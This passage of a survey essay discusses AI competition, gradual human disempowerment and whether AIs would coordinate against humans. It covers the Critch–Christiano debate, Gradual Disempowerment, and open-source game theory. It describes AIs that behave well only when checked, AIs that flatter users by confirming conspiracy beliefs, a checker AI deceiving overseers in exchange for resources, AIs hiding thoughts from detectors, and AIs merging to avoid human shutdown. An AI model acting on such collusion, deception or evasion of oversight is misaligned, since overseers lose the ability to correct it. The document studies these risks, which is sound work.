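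The wording of the story supports his objection. In the original, the firms' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters tuned for productive business practices. In the 2023 version, the firms imitate business leaders, who want market share and status as well as returns for shareholders. Neither version describes an AI that serves its owner. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy likewise objected that these systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense.

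Critch replied by describing how a loyal firm might drift from its board's wishes. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly with the board, which corrects any decisions it dislikes. These meetings slow the firm down, and its rivals are holding fewer of them, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without asking. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board decides that speed matters more. The boards face the same problem as the brokers, since each would like all the others to keep their check-ins but none can arrange it.

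Christiano didn't accept that this AI was aligned. If it keeps the board happy while moving further from what the board wants, or behaves well only when someone can check, it is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He also asked what the firm gains by becoming disloyal, since it could accumulate resources just as fast and still follow its shareholders' wishes about how to use them.

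The effect of dropping the check-ins depends largely on what they do. They may tell the AI things it doesn't know, such as how much noise the owners will tolerate near a school. Without them, a loyal AI will make more mistakes of this kind, but it will still know that its owners want to stay alive. Alternatively, the check-ins may be the only thing that makes the AI behave. In that case the AI was never loyal, and competition explains only why the board stopped watching it.

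Christiano's argument about the ending is therefore stronger than Critch's, because competition among AIs that reliably serve their owners does not explain why the owners die. Critch's account does explain how boards could lose most of their practical influence over their firms while getting richer, and how competition could push them to trust AIs that don't deserve it. Those problems are serious, but they are different from the one in the story.

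The defence also applies only to shareholders. Most people own little or nothing of the firms that affect them. They have relied instead on their leverage as workers and taxpayers, which automation may weaken.

### Alignment by degrees

Critch thought that Christiano was treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. Critch considered it a matter of degree, and thought it dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. His example was that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is far from 1. The result is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and even ten thousand multiplications reduce it to about 0.37.

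This arithmetic applies if every step loses a little and nothing is recovered. It might describe a chain of AIs in which each designs the next and passes on slightly distorted goals. It doesn't describe an AI that notices and fixes its errors, or one whose errors partly cancel out. Critch considered whether a sufficiently well-aligned AI would correct itself towards perfect alignment, but he doubted that many systems would be close enough for this to work. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could settle the question.

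Kosoy raised a different difficulty for Critch. Suppose each AI is aligned with its owner but the AIs cooperate badly. The owners could then ask their AIs to design better ways to cooperate. The AIs would also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative, even if they thought there was only a small chance that others would do the same. Kosoy thought the question needed more research but found it plausible that solving alignment for one AI and one owner would largely solve cooperation too.

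Critch argued that bargaining is the neglected problem. Technology companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their AIs do what the companies want, so another alignment researcher adds relatively little. Far fewer people work on how AI-run companies and countries could reach agreements. He also expected companies to make their AIs reliable enough to protect their own competitive position, which is a lower standard than making them safe for everyone.

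That answer is about where researchers should spend their time, and it can be right even if Kosoy is right about capable, aligned AIs. But her argument doesn't solve the commitment problem, since each board would have to believe that the others were holding their check-ins. The boards might also need permission, because competitors that agree to work more slowly look much like a cartel. Critch mentioned antitrust law as one reason boards fail to make such a bargain.

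Good forecasts wouldn't be enough either. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) formally models firms that can all see exactly how automation reduces workers' incomes, and with them the spending that all firms depend on. The firms still automate more than would be best for them as a group. The model deals with lost sales rather than lost control, but it has the same structure as Critch's boardrooms. Even if an AI accurately warned its board where competition was leading, the board might have no better option than to keep competing.

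### Could governments stop it?

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argued in the same comments that governments would intervene. The leading powers regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than imminent extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell presidents and generals that the race was about to kill everyone, including them. The governments that control most of the AI industry are few enough to negotiate with each other, and far enough ahead of smaller countries to slow down without being overtaken. Shulman compared the situation to avoiding nuclear war, which the great powers have managed so far, rather than to climate policy.

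Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance that a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI. These are one person's guesses, and he said both had fallen over the previous three years. Shulman agreed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also expected the most important coordination problems to come early, among the humans developing AI, before superhuman advisers are available to help.

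I find Shulman's argument convincing for a disaster that everyone can see coming. It is weaker if people lose influence slowly and stay comfortable, because advisers may never have an emergency to report. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, each decision to delegate could be reasonable even if together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge and change what AIs do. A government that wanted to protect those institutions might have to give up some growth every year to prevent a loss that never looks urgent.

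### The price of a slower firm

How fast would a firm that keeps people involved fall behind? Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest everything they earn. One has dropped its check-ins and grows at 12% a quarter. The other has kept them and grows at 10%. After *n* quarters, the faster firm's share of their combined size is

1.12ⁿ / (1.12ⁿ + 1.10ⁿ)

After 40 quarters, or ten years, the faster firm is about 93 times its original size and the slower one about 45 times, so the faster firm holds about 67% of the total. If the check-ins slowed growth much less, so that the two firms grew at 10% and 9.9% a quarter, the faster one would hold only about 51% after ten years and would take almost 200 years to reach 67%.

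Christiano thought the real gap would be small. In his example, the average person saves 99% of their income, while someone else saves 95% and spends the rest on things they value. He estimated that the second person's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. He added that taxes usually transfer much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

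The growth example also shows that a firm can fall behind without failing. The slower firm loses market share, but it is still 45 times larger than when it started. In Critch's stories, slower firms can't keep operating this way, and in Critch and Russell's account, almost all of them close or automate fully. That fits a market where customers buy from the cheapest supplier, since a 1% difference in cost could lose a firm most of its sales within months. It fits less well where customers are loyal or the product is hard to copy.

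The outcome also depends on whether making an AI safer slows a firm's growth once or permanently. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one stops growing for a quarter to make its AI safer while its rival grows by 12%. If they then grow at the same rate, the careful firm keeps about 47% of their combined size indefinitely. If the careful firm instead grows two percentage points less than its rival every quarter, its share keeps shrinking and falls to 10% after about 30 years.

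### What check-ins cost today

Software development gives a rough idea of how much human approval slows work today. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that when its coding agent asked users for permission as it worked, they approved 97% of the requests. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, which removes most of these requests, users completed about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested.

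If 25% more work meant growth of 12.5% a quarter instead of 10%, the faster firm would hold 71% of the two firms' combined size after ten years. That is a generous reading of the figure, because the customers chose auto mode themselves and may already have been more productive, and 25% more code changes rarely means 25% more profit. If the extra output didn't feed back into growth, the faster firm's share of total output would stay at 56%.

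People can also stay involved without approving every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with its models. Experienced users let the agent work alone for longer, but they interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. Supervising this way takes less time than constant approval, and it may well catch more problems than having a person approve 97 out of 100 requests.

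A check-in only works, however, if the person can still recognise a problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on automation and argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. People who face one request after another stop reading them closely. Those who rarely do the work themselves become worse at judging it, so they are poorly prepared when they need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training, rotating staff and adding deliberate pauses, all of which take time. Today's figures therefore probably understate what an effective check-in requires.

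### Tiny in the long run, larger at the start

Shulman had already made a more extreme version of the argument that holding human values barely slows a competitor. He imagined two civilisations spreading through space. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand. The Eudaimonians' probes must carry extra instructions about what to do once the expansion is over, but these might take up only a billionth of the probes' data storage. Since most of a probe is fuel, engines and machinery, the extra weight might slow it by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

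The argument works because the Eudaimonians can wait. They expand as fast as they can, like the Locusts, and put resources into happiness only when there is nothing left to reach. The reachable universe is also finite, so a tiny disadvantage doesn't have time to become a large one. Humans on Earth are less able to wait, because they need food and air throughout the race. The trillionth also leaves out whatever would be lost by consulting anyone. Shulman's probes carry their makers' values without asking them for permission, which is acceptable only if the makers can trust the probes completely.

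Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He worried about the early period, when ruthless organisations might quickly outcompete the rest. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group within A develops more efficient business practices that ignore those values, and A pulls ahead. B's easiest way to keep up is to copy that group or invest in it. Each step is too small to alarm a regulator, but over time the ruthless practices come to dominate both cultures.

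Christiano asked why the ruthless group would be ahead in the first place, since people who care about human flourishing can invest just as aggressively. Critch suggested that organisations with simple, shared goals find it easier to cooperate. Christiano replied that the firms in the Production Web are competitors, and that an American manufacturer that gave its best ideas to Chinese rivals would lose out to one that sold them. Critch responded that two firms could still offer each other lower prices when both gained. That is true, but firms that care about people could do the same, so the ruthless group's advantage remains unexplained.

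The early slowdown from check-ins doesn't depend on that advantage, though. Check-ins are most necessary while people can't yet tell whether an AI is trustworthy. If people later learn to verify that an AI will do what they want, they can safely let it work without them. Suppose this takes two years, and two firms start at the same size. If the careful firm grows at 10% a quarter and its rival at 12%, the careful firm would still hold 46% of their combined size at the end. In a market where customers leave within months, it might not last the two years.

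## Why might economies and states stop answering to people?

People who own no shares in AI-run firms still have some influence as workers, customers, voters, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken all of these roles at once, even if every AI did exactly what its operator asked. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
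2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
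6. If they all drift away from what people want, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive.

The argument depends most on the influence people have because institutions need them. A government may pay for schools partly because voters like them and partly because it needs educated workers to tax. If machines did the work, only the voters' wishes would remain, and a government might find those easier to ignore. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this influence because nobody has seen a society without it.

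### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of national output has gone to paying workers. People are both the main producers and the main customers. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and you can pay for it because you earn money too. If AI did all their jobs and yours, your taste in coffee would have much less influence on what gets produced.

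Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both. Besides competition between firms, they point to rules that favour machines. An employer owes a human worker a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but has almost no comparable obligations when it uses AI. Expecting automation can also encourage it. If students stop training as accountants because they expect AI to do the job, firms will have fewer accountants to hire and more reason to automate.

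Wages might not give much warning. In an illustration in the paper, inspired by simulations from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A hypothetical example shows how close the two can be. Suppose the economy grows thirtyfold and human spending only threefold, so that people's share of all spending falls from 70% to 7%. If prices stay the same, people can buy three times as much as before. But the supply of land is fixed, and if AI-run firms bid its price up tenfold, people can afford less than a third as much land as before. Owning shares in those firms might prevent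 this, if people's ownership rights remained enforceable.

### The state

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given citizens some power over them. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who may refuse orders, especially orders to shoot at a crowd that includes their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to weaken this check, and think a government might learn to predict and stop protests before they had any effect.

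Rulers would have several reasons to replace human administrators with AI systems. The AI systems could be faster and cheaper, and if the government controlled them properly, they wouldn't take bribes or build up their own power. A country that kept people in these jobs might also fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue even if AI wrote the laws.

The effect on taxes is easier to calculate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a state could raise by taxing work:

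(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and software, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, a tax on wages can raise at most about 46% of national income. If capital receives 90%, the maximum is under 10%, and if it receives 99%, about 1%. No tax rate on wages could then pay for a modern state.

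Irwin and colleagues suggest a *token tax*, a surcharge on the use of AI models. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for.) A 10% tax would add ten cents to each dollar final customers spend on AI, but businesses buying AI as an input would be exempt. This could replace the lost revenue. The state still wouldn't need its citizens as workers, but it would need them as customers, which gives them some leverage as long as they have money to spend. Irwin and colleagues want the tax passed early, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens.

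### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and the usual example is a country that depends on oil revenue. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. They expect a state that depends on AI profits to behave similarly.

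The evidence that oil makes states less democratic is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for other differences. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as their resource income grew. Perhaps many oil states were already undemocratic before they found oil.

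A large income from sources other than citizens' taxes doesn't have to ruin institutions that already work. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is. It saves much of the money in a national fund and continues to tax its citizens. Botswana has relied heavily on diamonds for decades and has held competitive elections since independence in 1966. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since then.

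Norway and Botswana still need people, however, because oil and diamond revenue can pay police officers but can't replace them. Both countries show that democracy can survive when the state has less need of its citizens' taxes, but they don't show that it can survive when the state doesn't need their labour or obedience either.

Undemocratic oil states are more reassuring about living standards than about political power. Gulf monarchies give their citizens healthcare, education and many public jobs, but little say in how the country is governed. This looks more like relative disempowerment than absolute. However, these rulers may be generous partly because they fear unrest, and better surveillance could reduce that fear.

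The Gulf also illustrates a problem with the argument. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but have almost no political influence, because the state can deport anyone who causes trouble and employers can hire someone else. Doing necessary work gives people power only if they can collectively refuse to do it. By contrast, pensioners elsewhere do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and defend their pensions very effectively. Perhaps their rights are secure only because they live among workers whom the state does need, but this is hard to test because there has never been a country in which almost everyone is a pensioner.

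### Culture

Until now, every idea has needed people to spread it. A destructive cult can spread, but if it ruins its members' lives, the cult eventually suffers as well. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people has limited how harmful a culture can become, and that the limit weakens once AI can create and pass on ideas itself. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of otherwise critical notes, calls this a great point.

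An early example of a pattern passing from one AI to another through the public record is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. People could then get other companies' models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread mainly because humans found it fascinating, so it does not show that such patterns can spread without a human audience.

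AI could also speed up cultural change. A system that tests thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory might find a very persuasive one before people have learned to recognise the previous version. Kulveit and colleagues do not think human culture would have to decline in quality, though. They compare its possible future to the present situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce elaborate art and reach wide audiences but have little influence on the countries around them.

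How far this goes depends partly on whether using more AI writers persuades more people. If a small budget can make writing about as engaging as it can be, people who fund 1% of the AI writers might compete well with those who fund the other 99%. It would also help if readers preferred ideas that were good for them, but they don't always.

### Why one loss might lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between social systems, such as economies and states, can be harmful as easily as helpful. Governments can correct companies through regulation, and voters can replace governments. But tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape public policy and public attitudes.

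A solution in one area can also put more strain on another. If AI eliminates most wages and the state gives everyone an income instead, people come to depend completely on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* compares this kind of answer to a shell game. Someone worried about the economy is told that the state will fix it, and someone worried about the state is told that culture will, although all three are coming to need people less at the same time.

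But the same connections could protect people. Citizens start with most of the money and all of the votes, and could use each to defend the other. Kulveit and colleagues expect the harmful effects to prevail because companies want profits, states want to keep up with rivals, and individuals want the convenience of AI. These pressures are real, but nobody has measured whether they outweigh those that protect people.

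If people lost their power over economies and states, the loss could be hard to reverse because they would need that power to win it back. Even terrible governments in the past relied on people, and tended to collapse if they could not support their populations. An automated state could keep running even if it failed its people. A country that tried to return power to humans might also become poorer and weaker than its neighbours.

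That explains why recovery would be difficult, but not why it would be impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they have lost it for good. People under a dictatorship may have very little influence and still get it back. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that identifying the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised is an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the concept still needs a formal definition, even for military AI alone, and warns that the decline may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority.

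### Whose AI runs the ministry?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, arguing that the story is convincing only if it includes either misaligned AI or a small group of people taking power from everyone else. A minister with a loyal AI adviser could ask whether a proposed reform would leave her powerless, and reject it if so. If the AIs were loyal and wiser than their human predecessors, handing them more of the work might be good.

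Defenders of the argument reply that a ministry's AI would serve the ministry rather than the minister, and they compare this to the British monarchy. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has no real say in how much it collects or what happens to the money. A future citizen or minister could likewise have formal authority but no power.

The history of the monarchy only partly supports them. Parliament's side executed one king after a civil war, and another lost his throne in 1688. British kings knew they were losing power, and several fought to keep it. Still, the comparison clarifies what the two sides disagree about. If powerful individuals control the AIs in their institutions, some humans will probably keep power, though perhaps very few. If the AIs instead serve an institution's own survival and growth, everyone in the institution could follow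 the rules and still lose control of it.

Some people doubt that losing power this way would be bad. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), a forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that few people now regret it. He suggested that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power might also be good from an impartial point of view. But that depends heavily on what takes over from humans, and the aristocrats gave way to other people, who had much the same needs for food, safety and company.

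### A model of governments that only react

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models part of this story mathematically. *Policy myopia* means attending to visible crises while neglecting slower, larger dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select news to attract attention make this worse. Governments react to one outrage after another and leave more decisions to AI because human deliberation is slow. Experts on prevention move to emergency work or quit. Eventually nobody in government can challenge the AI's recommendations, which still reflect the values its designers gave it decades earlier.

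The central equation describes *C*, the human capacity to challenge and change what the AI recommends:

C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − αU)

*D* is the share of decisions that the AI makes without human deliberation. *U* is 1 if people's capacity goes unused that year, and 0 if they use it. (This α is not the one in the tax formula.) Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If the AI makes half the decisions and people's capacity goes unused, that capacity shrinks by 4% + 9% = 13% a year, and about 12% of it is left after 15 years. *D* rises as outrage grows and capacity falls, which speeds up the decline.

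With these values, governments pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Slower decline delays it to 40 or 50 years, and faster decline brings it forward to 8 to 12. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions delay it by about seven years. Only a much larger redesign, with protected budgets for prevention and compulsory human deliberation, avoids it.

Sahoo's model shows how fast capacity would decline, but the decline itself is an assumption. Nothing in the equation can make capacity grow, because governments in the model never hire or train anyone. Capacity therefore falls whenever the AI makes any decisions alone, for any positive δ. Sahoo takes the identical ending at every speed as a sign of robustness, but it follows from this assumption.

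The data behind the numbers are also weak. One source for the claim that skills fade by 10–20% a month is an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. As a historical test, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a drop from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The federal government spent over $2 trillion in 2007, so the percentages can't be right. Even with correct figures, the test would mostly cover budgets from before governments used much AI. Sahoo acknowledges that the test covers only one country, that the parameters are very uncertain and that real governments can change suddenly.

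### What people ask an AI assistant to decide

The evidence on how individuals use AI is better. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe false things, to adopt moral judgments that weren't really their own, or to act against their own values. Losing a skill didn't count by itself, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to go where they want. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

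Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically the user proposed a theory, such as that they were the target of a conspiracy, and Claude enthusiastically confirmed it. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. These figures may be too low, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

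About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. At 100 million conversations a day, even a problem that occurs in 0.076% of them would affect 76,000.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. This might reflect changes in Claude, in who left ratings, or in how willing users were to discuss their problems. Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, but they were much less positive when there were signs that they had acted against their own values.

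The study covers only one company's assistant, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they usually couldn't see what people did afterwards. They also warn that their automated ratings do not give precise rates.

Individual people depending on AI in conversations is not evidence that people are losing influence across society. A man who lets Claude write his break-up message can still vote, strike and refuse to pay for things, and a country could automate its workforce and army even if nobody there asked a chatbot for personal advice. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be connected if teams of people and AIs outcompete people working alone and produce work that reflects human values less and less, but they did not test whether this is happening.

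### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. Jedlička thinks they contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse and almost none that slows the decline. People notice what is happening to them and organise, and so do their opponents.

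Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička expects people whose jobs or closest relationships depend on AI to defend it, which could lead to open conflict between the two groups.

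The belief that very powerful AI is coming could also cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives, and that upheaval could change whether or how it comes. A bank can fail in a similar way, when enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička calls the AI case a *social singularity*. He also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. That makes a single worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

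Kulveit and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Jedlička's criticism, but their 2025 paper already answers part of it. They predict that AI policing would make revolt much harder, and explain how attempts to push back through the state could leave people more dependent on it. They say much less about early resistance, when the police are still human and employers still need workers, so the criticism is strongest there.

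The government sent soldiers against the Luddites, though, and the machines stayed. British workers gained much more over the following century, when they formed unions and won the vote, partly because factories couldn't run without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers who lose to AI would not have that leverage to recover later.

Jedlička does not predict that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest suddenly breaks out. He leaves the question of when each of his mechanisms would be decisive to later research.

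## Would AIs make agreements that leave humans out?

Resistance would be easier if some of the AIs took the humans' side. Powerful AIs with different goals are rivals, so people might hope to play them off against each other, for instance by rewarding one for exposing another's schemes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this would fail. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first published in 2022, he imagines twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than people at nearly everything) with twenty different goals. He thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

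His reason is that the AIs could make deals by reasoning about one another's code, which humans can't do reliably. In his example, one AI designs molecular machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. The humans have a second AI check the designs, but it secretly wants to fill the universe with paperclips. The first AI could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment, both AIs do better by deceiving the humans than by serving them.

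AIs would make agreements that leave out human interests only if they could trust one another and had no good reason to include those interests. Trust among AIs doesn't guarantee that they would leave human interests out, because people can benefit from an agreement they had no part in and couldn't check, as children do from a custody settlement.

### Programs that read each other's code

Much of the theory of trust between AIs concerns simple programs that read each other's source code before they act. It usually starts with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the problem that the two brokers faced. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Two programs that can't read each other's code both defect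 and get 0.

Programs that can read each other's code have other options. The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two exact copies cooperate, but a difference of one character would stop them.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a more flexible program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all mathematical proofs up to a certain length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects.

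It is harder to see what DUPOC does against a copy of itself, since each copy seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics, around 95% guessed that both searches would fail and both copies would defect. In fact both cooperate, as long as the length limit is generous enough. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Write a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs will cooperate."
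2. Suppose S does have a proof. By combining S with the fact that it has a proof, the programs can prove that both will cooperate.
3. A program that finds a proof of cooperation cooperates. So if S has a proof, both programs will cooperate. That is exactly the content of S, so S is true.
4. This reasoning is itself a proof of S, so both programs cooperate.

Neither side can gain by switching to a program that defects. DUPOC would find no proof of cooperation and defect too, so the switcher would get 0 instead of 2. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed the result with a computer-checked proof. They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds spread. Every population that began with a random mix ended in full cooperation.

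DUPOC defects against an opponent it can't analyse, just as it does against a cheat. Critch and colleagues point out that it won't cooperate with programs that have tangled "spaghetti code", even if they are meant to cooperate. Human brains are at least as tangled. Being trusting doesn't help either. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DUPOC exploits a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, with DUPOC scoring 3 and the trusting program −1.

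Human institutions are easier to inspect than human brains, though. Critch and colleagues suggest that two organisations could inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, then sign a statement that each will cooperate once it knows the other will. An AI might be able to make a similar agreement with a government whose laws and records are public, but the government would still have trouble inspecting the AI.

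### How well could AIs read one another?

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, while a large AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. The sceptical LessWrong post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares AIs reading each other's code to people looking at each other's brain scans.

AI models have become good at reading ordinary code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments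 and telltale class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name. Today's models are much stronger, but neural networks would still be far harder for them to read than these programs.

AIs might be able to make some deals even if they sometimes misjudge whether a rival will cooperate. Suppose an AI is right 88% of the time when it predicts cooperation. In the game above, cooperating with such rivals earns it an average of 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 1 = 1.64, compared with 0 from mutual defection. If betrayal meant a loss of 100 instead of 1, the average would be about −10. So AIs might learn to trust each other in everyday trade long before they could safely plan a coup together.

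An AI also needs to know that the code it reads is the code its rival runs. Duclaux and colleagues considered players that can replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but behaves however the player chooses. If both players can do this, transparency no longer helps and both programs defect again.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that humans won't be able to inspect AIs, because a clever AI can choose what it shows, and training it against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to hide them. An AI inspecting another AI would face the same problems, perhaps with a cleverer opponent. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to solve these problems. He may be right, but that could take time, and until then AIs might find humans no harder to trust than other AIs.

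### Redesigns, successors and merged goals

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggests ways besides inspection for AIs to build trust: they could redesign themselves, build a new AI together or fuse their minds.

An AI that others can't read could rebuild itself in a form they can read. *Proof of Collusion*, a forum post on the same theory, also proposes this. The AI would need to understand its own goals well enough to transfer them to the new design, which amounts to solving the alignment problem for itself. It would also have to convince the others that no copy of the old version was still running. People can't rebuild their brains this way, and they might not understand the AI's new design.

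In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Dai (2008) proposed that two AIs could build a joint successor, a third AI that would pursue a weighted average of their goals and receive everything they own. He compared this with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts. If they merge, they avoid some of this, but their managers may pursue their own interests. A joint successor could avoid both problems. The two AIs would have to check only the new AI, and only while they were building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

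The AIs would still have to agree on more than the weights. Suppose a paperclip AI has a weight of 0.6 and a staple AI 0.4, and each values every extra unit of resources equally. If *x* is the share that goes to paperclips, the successor maximises

0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*

This is highest when *x* is 1, so the successor makes only paperclips. The staple AI would never agree to that, so the two would need to fix their shares in advance or draw lots. If each AI valued extra resources less the more it had, they could share. With logarithmic utilities, for example, the successor maximises 0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln(1 − *x*), which gives paperclips 60% of the resources.

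AIs could also merge without building a successor if each changed its own goals to a common set. Dai thought they would need a trusted third party to check the changes, so merging might stop when only two groups were left. But large neural networks may not contain a clear list of goals to average. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that if they don't, merging would be about as realistic for AIs as for people. A commenter replied that AIs could negotiate a compromise and build a successor around it without writing down their goals as a formula.

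In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans can't count on being protected by such laws. Dai also argued that safer AIs could be at a disadvantage. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with AIs that don't, because the merged AI would either be under human control or not.

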